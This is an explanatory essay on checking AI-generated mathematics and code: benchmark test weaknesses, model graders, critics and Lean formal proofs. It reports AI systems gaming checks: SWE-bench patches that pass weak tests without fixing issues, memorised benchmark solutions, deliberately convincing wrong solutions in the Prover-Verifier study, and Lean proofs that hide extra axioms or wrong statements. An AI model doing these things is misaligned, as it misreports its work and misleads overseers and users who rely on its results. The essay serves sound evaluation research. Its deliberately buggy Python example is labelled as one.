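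First Proof presents the negative scores in its third round as an incentive to give no answer instead of a wrong one. It does not tie their size to the time that referees spend, but the scores still penalize a system for some of the work its wrong answers create, because a blank takes no time to read. Under the earlier rules, a system lost nothing by submitting a hopeless proof, while two or three experts had to work out why it failed. Siege spared the referees that work on the five problems it left blank.

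### Checking 722 manuscripts

First Proof's second round used 30 referees for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about one and a half working days per solution. At that rate, grading the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 would take about 1,100 working days. This estimate is rough, since the manuscripts may be longer or shorter than the First Proof solutions, which could run to 12 pages. First Proof's referees also had human solutions to compare with, which someone checking a new result would not have.

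OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, 0.4% of the release, the next day. This percentage is not an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only mistakes found within a day. The withdrawals also give little reason to doubt the other 719 manuscripts. Many of those results could well be correct, given how well recent systems did on First Proof. But First Proof chose problems that mathematicians had already solved with fairly short proofs, so its success rates cannot simply be applied to OpenAI's collection.

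Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts depended on the same faulty construction, which suggests that an expert can start by checking any construction or lemma that several results share, because a mistake there can affect all of them. A computer-checked formal proof can save much of the line-by-line reading, but *From Solvers to Research* emphasises that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

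## What tests and code review miss

Programs are easier to check than written proofs because anyone can run them, but most have to handle far more inputs than anyone could try. The Python function below should find the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list.

```python
def largest_total(numbers):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for n in numbers:
        current = max(0, current + n)
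        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The function keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and returns the highest value it reached. For the list 2, −1, 3, the running total is 2, then 1, then 4, and the function correctly returns 4. For −3, −1, −2, the total never rises above zero, so the function returns 0, but the right answer is −1, the middle number by itself. The non-empty lists it fails on are exactly those whose numbers are all negative.

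Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of AI-generated code and found that functional bugs, in which code does not do what it should, were among the most frequently reported. Whether this function has such a bug depends on the instructions. The same code would be correct if the programmer had allowed an empty selection, with a total of zero.

### How likely a test is to find a bug

Suppose that a bug affects a share *f* of all inputs and that a tester draws *n* inputs at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that at least one test finds it is

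$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a bug affects 2% of inputs, two tests find it about 4% of the time (1 − 0.98² = 0.040) and 34 tests find it about half the time (1 − 0.98³⁴ = 0.497). In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the incomplete reward used two tests, and the full sets contained 34 on average. Finding the bug 95% of the time would take 149 tests.

People rarely choose test inputs at random, and the simple examples that come to mind can reveal fewer errors than random ones. A programmer who checks the function above might try 1, 2, 3 and then 2, −1, 3. A hundred more lists like these would not reveal the error, because each contains a positive number.

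Random lists are not much better. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a list of ten is entirely negative once in 1,024 times, and 34 such lists would expose the bug about 3% of the time. A tester who looks for *edge cases*, the unusual inputs at the limits of what a program must handle, would try a single number, a list of zeros and a list of negative numbers, the last of which would expose the bug immediately.

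### Extra tests on short programs

Early tests of language models often used few inputs. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, averaged 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1 with a system called EvalPlus. They gave ChatGPT a reference solution for each task and used it to generate about 30 inputs, including difficult ones. A program then created many more inputs by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A model's code passed if its output matched the reference solution's on every input.

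With additional tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 14% of the solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong. One function by ChatGPT was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them, then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The output happened to be in the right order for all the original tests.

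Some rankings also changed. ChatGPT scored at least as well as two open models on the original tests but below both on the larger set.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues cut the collection to about 16 tests per task, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full set. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong code from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on a selection of these combined with the original tests, about 14 per task in total. It scored 86.0% on a selection designed to run every branch of the reference solution. Running a faulty line of code reveals the mistake only if the input makes it affect the output.

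Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, including a date-checking function that rejected 31 December 1999. Its human author had left out a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

### Patches that pass without fixing the problem

These models are long out of date, but researchers have found similar weaknesses in tests of larger programming tasks. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real *issue*, a report of a fault or a missing feature in an open-source project. The model receives the issue and the project's code and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that software engineers checked.

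Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three coding systems' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human developers had changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then had a language model write new tests on which the AI patch and the human patch would behave differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. An issue may allow more than one solution, so a difference in behaviour is not always a mistake. The researchers therefore inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong.

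From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The two percentages multiply to only 8.5%, so the estimate presumably also includes patches that failed the project's other tests.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic simplification turned off, the library failed to create ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary. The human developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, whereas the AI patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off. The patch removed the error reported in the issue, but it also made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark did not test such a point.

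Weak tests still inflate the scores of more recent systems. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and looked for tests that would reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

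This does not mean that wrong patches became more common between the two studies, because Yu and colleagues used different systems and searched for errors differently. Their figure also depends on the new tests being fair, since a test can be wrong too.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

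In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. One task was to add type information to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human developer had happened to choose, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one human patch fixed three faults in a SymPy function, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to models covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

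The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. Flawed tests can cause such failures, so the selection would contain unusually many of them. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of all 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not select may contain more. Mismatched tasks seem to be common across the benchmark. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an audit by Wang, Xu and He found that the issue did not match the human developers' change in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

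Some models pass even these tests, perhaps because they remember the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such a setting. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some original solutions or details of the task descriptions, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

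When tests accept some wrong code and reject some correct code, the two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a score. Suppose a system writes correct patches for 70 of 100 issues, and the tests reject 7 of those but accept 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its score is 73%, close to the true 70%. But anyone who uses the 73 passing patches gets 10 wrong ones (a false trust of 14%) and misses 7 correct ones.

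OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

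The second audit found many tests that were too strict and others that checked too little. The engineers judged that checking too little was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best published pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones. Some of those passes may have been incomplete solutions, and others may have been correct guesses about what the tests required.

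### What maintainers would accept

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unsuitable for a project, for example because its code is hard to read or repeats something the project already does elsewhere. The *maintainers*, the people responsible for a project, normally decide whether to *merge* a change (add it to the main version of the code). METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how maintainers judged AI patches.

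METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from a model. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but could not run their usual automatic checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, which had not been told to write any.

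The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had accepted every one. METR divided the models' scores by this figure to allow for the reviewers' strictness. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have refused about half of the AI patches that had passed. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the automated tests.

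The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: the code was poor in quality (for instance, it was too long or ignored the project's conventions), it broke something else in the project, or it failed to solve the issue. Only the last two mean that the program behaves wrongly, so the result does not show that half of the passing patches were wrong.

The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the issue. Fewer of Claude 4 Opus's patches failed the automated tests, but more had poor code quality as their only fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

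METR's comparison disadvantaged the models in some ways. A human developer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer criticises it, whereas the models had one attempt. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the human rate. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The experiment covered only three projects, and the models are now a year or more old, so the size of the gap may be different today.

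METR also tested whether the benchmark rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed, which covered 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI's audit looked for tests that *could* reject a correct solution, in tasks that a strong model often failed, while METR checked whether the tests *had* rejected one, in a small sample. Both results can be true because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

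### Review when output doubles

A maintainer in METR's experiment was paid to review each patch. In a company, developers have to review their colleagues' code as well as write their own, and with AI the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging.

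The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
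| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI was not the only possible cause. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The total number of pull requests tripled because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. Reviewers commented on about as many as before but approved twice as many without comment.

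The merge rate was essentially flat according to He and colleagues, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers would also keep it high. Reverts, which remove a change after it has been merged, are a better measure, and their share of pull requests declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

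These results are evidence against a sudden increase in serious, obvious failures. If AI code had regularly stopped the company's product from working, developers would probably have reverted more of it. But developers revert a change only if they notice an error and decide that removing the whole change is the best response. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious error and developers find and revert 40% of those, or 2% of all changes. If the error rate doubles to 10% but developers find and revert only 20% of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 2%.

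A developer may also correct a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimated that by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI code. Rapid growth can also hold down the share of reverts for a while, because reverts of last month's changes are counted against this month's larger total. A security flaw or a design that makes later work harder may not lead to a revert for years.

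The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI work were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, so the decline in human review was not concentrated in AI code. The AI-labelled pull requests also received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to merging.

### Which changes people leave unreviewed

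*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI pull requests, but the difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few people who submit a lot of AI code may therefore account for most of the difference.

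In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. If reviewers concentrated on the people least familiar with a project, one would expect the opposite.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's in every month it covered. He et al. found longer reviews for AI code, but they compared similar changes by the same authors, whereas the monthly figures are typical merging times for what may be very different work.

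Maintainers seem to consider risk when they decide what to review. Among projects that merged changes without review, the no-review rate for agents' work was 25% for bug fixes, 41% for reorganising existing code and 69% for tests, while the rates for human work ranged only from 8% to 14%. A bad test does not directly change what the program does for its users, but it can hide a mistake in the code, because an agent that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in both. If an agent wrote the function at the start of this section along with a test that expects 0 for the list −3, −1, −2, the wrong function would pass, and the test would fail if a later programmer corrected the function.

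## How well models grade and criticise solutions

A *model grader* is a language model that judges whether a solution is correct. It can make the same mistake as the model it assesses, just as a test written by an agent can repeat a mistake in the agent's code. Developers use model graders anyway because expert refereeing, like First Proof's, takes a lot of time.

### What a grader receives and returns

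The easiest task for a model grader is to compare a final answer with a known correct one. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on this task with those of human graders. The model accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. The main difficulty is recognising the same answer in a different form, such as "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)".

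Grading a proof takes more information. In IMO-ProofBench, the same team's set of 60 olympiad-style problems, the grader receives the problem, a reference solution, problem-specific marking guidelines and the candidate proof. It is instructed to study the reference, verify every step of the candidate proof and watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct. It then writes an analysis and returns a score of 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress that the guidelines mention, or 0. Human experts could give the same proofs any whole number from 0 to 7.

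A developer can also run the grader several times and average the scores, or accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Suppose each run accepts a flawed proof 40% of the time and rejects a sound one 10% of the time, and the runs make their mistakes independently. If three runs must all accept a proof, only 6.4% of flawed proofs get through (0.4³), but 27% of sound proofs are rejected (1 − 0.9³). If the runs tend to miss the same flaws, more flawed proofs will get through.

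### Why a high correlation can hide accepted errors

Luong and colleagues tested their proof grader on 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 public models. The correlation between the models' average scores from the grader and from human experts was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. For 170 internal models, which the team had built while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87. The internal models may have been more alike than the public ones, which would lower the correlation even if the grader judged each proof just as well.

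These figures show that the grader can rank models, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular proof it accepts is correct. For example, a grader might accept every correct proof and 40% of wrong ones from three models that each write 100 proofs.

| Right proofs | Proofs the grader accepts | Wrong proofs among those accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 36 | 78% |
| 50 | 70 | 20 | 29% |
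| 90 | 94 | 4 | 4% |

The grader gives each model a score of 40 plus 0.6 times its true score, so the correlation between the two scores is exactly 1. Yet the grader accepts 40% of wrong proofs, and most of the proofs it accepts from the weakest model are wrong. Correlation does not change when an error shifts or stretches all the scores in the same way. Averaging over 30 problems also hides mistakes on single proofs, because a score too high on one problem can offset a score too low on another.

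The real grader's most common confusion was between 0 and 1 point, which makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether a proof is correct. However, Luong and colleagues also found that it tended to score too generously and often missed plausible-looking logical errors. One proof about four positive numbers started from two facts:

$$x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$$

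It concluded that $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$ from the fact that both quantities are smaller than a third, which doesn't show which of the two is larger. For the numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1, both facts hold, but the conclusion would make 25.3 at least as large as 100. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake in the inequality proof that the judges of the Open Proof Corpus rejected.

The grader could also be too harsh. One geometry proof used an approach that was not covered in the reference solution or the guidelines, and its main lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply. The human expert gave it 6 points out of 7, but the grader marked the whole solution as wrong. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checking whenever an individual result matters, and they used human grades for all their main results.

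### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Models grade much worse without a reference solution. Luong and colleagues asked several models to sort 1,000 expert-graded proofs into four categories, with only the problem for context. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 54%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44%. Skill at writing proofs did not guarantee accurate grading, as the version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad was right 50% of the time.

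Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, tried to measure the value of the reference separately from that of the marking scheme. Their full procedure collects several human solutions to a problem, finds the one closest to the candidate solution, breaks it into its main ideas, divides seven points among them and grades the candidate against that scheme. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solutions to 2025 olympiad problems and on 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems. The table gives the average distance between the model's score and the human one, in points out of seven.

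| What the grader used | 2025 olympiads | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and candidate only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a reference and a marking scheme | 1.26–1.50 | 1.19–1.36 |

The reference alone helped only a little on the first set, and most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. Running the same grader repeatedly and averaging its scores brought no consistent gain in most versions.

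The simplest grader's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human scores on the 2025 problems, but its error (2.32 points) was larger than the error from giving every solution the average human score (1.87 points). It almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that deserved none. Mahdavi and colleagues nevertheless report that this grader and the other versions were fairly good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones. A large average error can therefore make a grader look worse at accepting or rejecting proofs than it is, and a high correlation can make it look better. Anyone relying on a grader's approval needs to know its false acceptance rate on the kind of proofs they intend to check.

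### Proofs of new results

A new result has no reference solution, so the grader has to find errors from the proof alone. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make this easier. A model first rewrites the proof as short modules, each stating in ordinary mathematical language what it assumes, what it concludes and why. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results that module depends on as given. In another call, the model decides which objections are serious. The proof passes only if every run of the procedure accepts it.

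In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is false for the set {1, −2}. A reader of a long argument may remember the earlier result as slightly stronger than it was, whereas the module puts the exact statement next to the step that uses it.

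Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on research mathematics, using proofs that referees had marked in First Proof's second round. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the proofs before checking them, it found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, and 77% of its objections matched one of those errors. When it checked the original proofs instead, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched.

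The test set had only 16 proofs. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total, so the new method's advantage is only about three errors. Three correct proofs are far too few to estimate how often the method would reject a correct proof. The test set also excluded proofs on which the referees disagreed, which were probably among the hardest to judge, and all proofs from one especially error-prone system. GPT-5.5 prepared the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched them, so its misreadings could have affected the scores.

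Results were less encouraging on a larger set of 100 mathematical papers, each with a known error that its authors had later corrected, though these results came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that did not match a known error, but some of these may have been valid, because the authors had not necessarily found every mistake.

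### Graders that are too strict

Most of these graders were too lenient, but a model can also mark too harshly. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university course. Two copies of the model independently graded each part using the instructor's solution and marking scheme, and a third copy chose the better of the two gradings.

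Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of the solutions 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time but with the model only 33% of the time.

The model often identified a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. When the assistants disagreed with each other, it was often because one of them had missed an error, so agreement with human graders is an imperfect standard. The study covers one course and a small model from early 2025, but later models may have the same problem with unwritten conventions, because any grader has to be told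 which steps a class may skip.

The same grader can be lenient with one model and strict with another. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and three human experts judged proofs of 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, the study of networks. GPT-4o accepted 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, while the experts accepted 12% on average. GPT-4o accepted none of the proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote when prompted to reason step by step, while the experts accepted 18%. Those answers averaged over 7,600 words, and the experts also found them hard to follow. Each percentage is based on 11 proofs, so a 15-point difference is fewer than two proofs, but the results suggest that one correction for leniency would not suit every model.

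### Critics that help people judge

A model can also point out possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted mistakes into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

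CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct code. Teams of a person and the model found about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so people seem to have contributed mainly by filtering the model's suggestions. One would expect this if people find it easier to check a specific objection than to search a whole program for faults.

Another OpenAI paper from the same year, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to make the solutions themselves easier to judge. It trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. The paper's method rewarded one larger model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and another for incorrect solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the first model's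 solutions, which had become clearer, and worse at judging the second's, whose mistakes had become more convincing.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, but the ideas are still current. AI now reviews most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. Barkallah and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, training models to write proofs as separate modules from the start, which would continue the work on solutions that are easy to check.

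Mahinpei and colleagues found that the model that marked too strictly could still write useful criticism. They asked 13 former teaching assistants to rank anonymous comments on students' proofs. Where a graduate, an undergraduate and the model had all commented, the assistants ranked the model's comments first 28 times out of 81 and the graduate's 25 times. They valued the detail in the model's comments when a proof had major errors but found them too wordy when a proof was largely right. The survey measured which comments the assistants preferred, so it does not show whether the comments helped anyone grade more accurately.

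### Errors in published mathematics

Recent models also find errors in work that mathematicians have already made public. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) summarises a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The table gives the most serious kind of problem the model reported in each paper.

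| Problem reported | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the wording, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified and classified by severity", but his summary does not say whether people or another model did this. Until that is clear, the figures are best read as counts of errors that the model reported and that mathematicians may not have confirmed. An explicit counterexample is at least easier to check than a vague complaint about a proof.

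The earlier figures still give a rough idea of how often human work contains errors, although some of those papers probably involved AI too. About 6% had a reported major error. The search could find only false theorems, whereas First Proof's referees also rejected faulty proofs of true statements, so comparing this 6% with the share of a model's proofs that the referees rejected would be misleading.

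Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had begun to check their drafts with AI and fix the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him that they do this. At the earlier rate, the model would have reported major errors in about eight of the later 137 papers, but it reported them in two. The difference is probably not due to chance, but with only two such papers, the size of the fall is very uncertain. More than a quarter of papers from this period acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger notes that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote. If so, part of the fall would be due to errors becoming harder to detect.

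*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with clearer human confirmation. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was his own paper, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem that still seems to be true. His co-author had found the same mistake a few months earlier. The AI also found counterexamples to published theorems.

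Five correct flags out of five is a good result, but it would happen 5% of the time even if only 55% of such flags were right. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. He values the method because he can often verify an objection in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. This advantage applies only when the model raises an objection, because otherwise the reader has nothing to verify. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar checker, built with GPT-5, for published papers on AI.

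### When the solver and the grader share a weakness

A grader is least useful when it misses the solver's own errors. Luong and colleagues tested a system by Huang and Yang in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks and corrects its own solution, and returns it only after the solution has passed the check five times. If an attempt fails, the system can start again, and up to 100 attempts can run in parallel. On the 30 harder problems it returned 28 solutions, but human experts gave it only 24.8% of the available points, so the solutions that had passed five checks averaged less than 2 points out of 7. Passing the checks was therefore poor evidence that a proof was correct, although the system scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which got 17.6%.

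Even a small false acceptance rate is a problem when a model keeps trying until a solution passes. Suppose that 2% of the model's attempts at a hard problem are right, and that the grader accepts all of these and 4% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts two right solutions and about four wrong ones, so the first solution to pass is probably wrong. This would happen even if the grader's mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

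Repeating the check helps little if the grader misses the same errors each time. In the First Proof test, one run of the method by Barkallah and colleagues found 66% of the errors. Two runs that missed errors independently would together have found 88%, but even more than two runs found only 71%. All the runs used the same rewritten version of each proof, which would make their results more alike. But GPT-5.5 also gained almost nothing from repeated readings of the original proofs.

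One response is to change what the grader sees. Barkallah and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues in which a grader kept missing a basic mistake shared by a whole family of proposed proofs. Dang's team had the model check individual lemmas from the proofs in a fresh conversation, without the surrounding argument. Using a different model as the grader may also help, but models from different developers learn from much of the same mathematics and could share some blind spots.

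*Self-preference* is a separate problem, in which a grader marks its own writing higher than equally good work by others. Nader and colleagues were testing GPT-5, so they chose GPT-4o as the judge to reduce this risk. GPT-4o accepted 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts accepted 81%, so there is no sign that it favoured the newer OpenAI model, although with only 11 problems a moderate bias could easily go undetected. This choice also meant that a weaker model was judging a stronger one's proofs.

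A grader that accepts more wrong proofs from its own model than from others may be responding to their style or failing to detect their mistakes. To find out which, a researcher could have another model rewrite the same proofs in a different style without correcting the mistakes. If the grader then rejected more of them, it had been responding to the style. If it accepted just as many, it was probably unable to detect the mistakes.

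## What machine-checked proofs guarantee

A language model that grades a proof can miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. A formal proof avoids this problem because it is checked by a program that applies fixed rules of logic to every step, not by a language model. A confident tone or an appeal to a famous theorem therefore has no effect on the result.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a widely used system for writing and checking formal proofs. In Lean, the inequality that the student tried to prove, restricted to positive numbers, looks like this:

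```lean
theorem at_least_two (a : ℝ) (h : 0 < a) : 2 ≤ a + 1 / a
```

In words, if *a* is a real number greater than 0, then *a* + 1/*a* is at least 2. The label `h` marks a hypothesis, and the theorem's name has no effect on its meaning. Symbols such as ℝ and ≤ get their meaning from definitions, most of them in Mathlib, a large mathematics library that Lean users share.

To prove the statement, a person or a model usually writes *tactics*, which are commands such as "rewrite this expression" or "use induction". The tactics build a *proof term*, a complete record of the logical steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that this term proves exactly the statement given. *From Solvers to Research* explains that nobody has to trust the tactics, because acceptance depends on the kernel's check.

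The kernel could contain a bug, but Lean's reference manual describes it as small enough for others to write their own version. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents such a version, which can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. If both programs accept a proof, a bug in only one of them can't explain why it was accepted.

Proofs also rest on *axioms*, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, and mathematicians use them routinely.

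When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from its hypotheses, given the definitions and axioms. This is a far stronger guarantee than a referee, a set of tests or a model grader can give. But it covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what a reader thinks it means. Adding one hypothesis to the example is enough to make it worthless:

```lean
theorem at_least_two (a : ℝ) (h : 0 < a) (h' : a < 0) : 2 ≤ a + 1 / a := by
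  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` looks for contradictions between inequalities. It finds one immediately, because no number is both positive and negative. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the theorem, and would also accept it with a million in place of the 2. The theorem is true, but it applies to no number. The conflict is easy to see here, but in a long development it could be between definitions several files apart.

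### How a certificate can mislead

In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao published advice on judging AI-generated Lean proofs. He wrote that formalisation can provide extremely high confidence when used correctly, but that the resulting "certificate" may be worthless if a model writes the Lean proof without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof might add axioms, use malicious code, or prove a subtly wrong statement on a technicality. Tao considered the last of these a particular risk when AI has also written the statement.

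An author can add an axiom that states the hardest step of a proof, or even the result itself, or write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Both are easy to detect because Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a proof depends on. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the list should contain only the three standard axioms, and the entry `sorryAx` means the proof is unfinished. An extra axiom may be reasonable if it stands for a known result that is too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025), writing on Lean's discussion forum, thought every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

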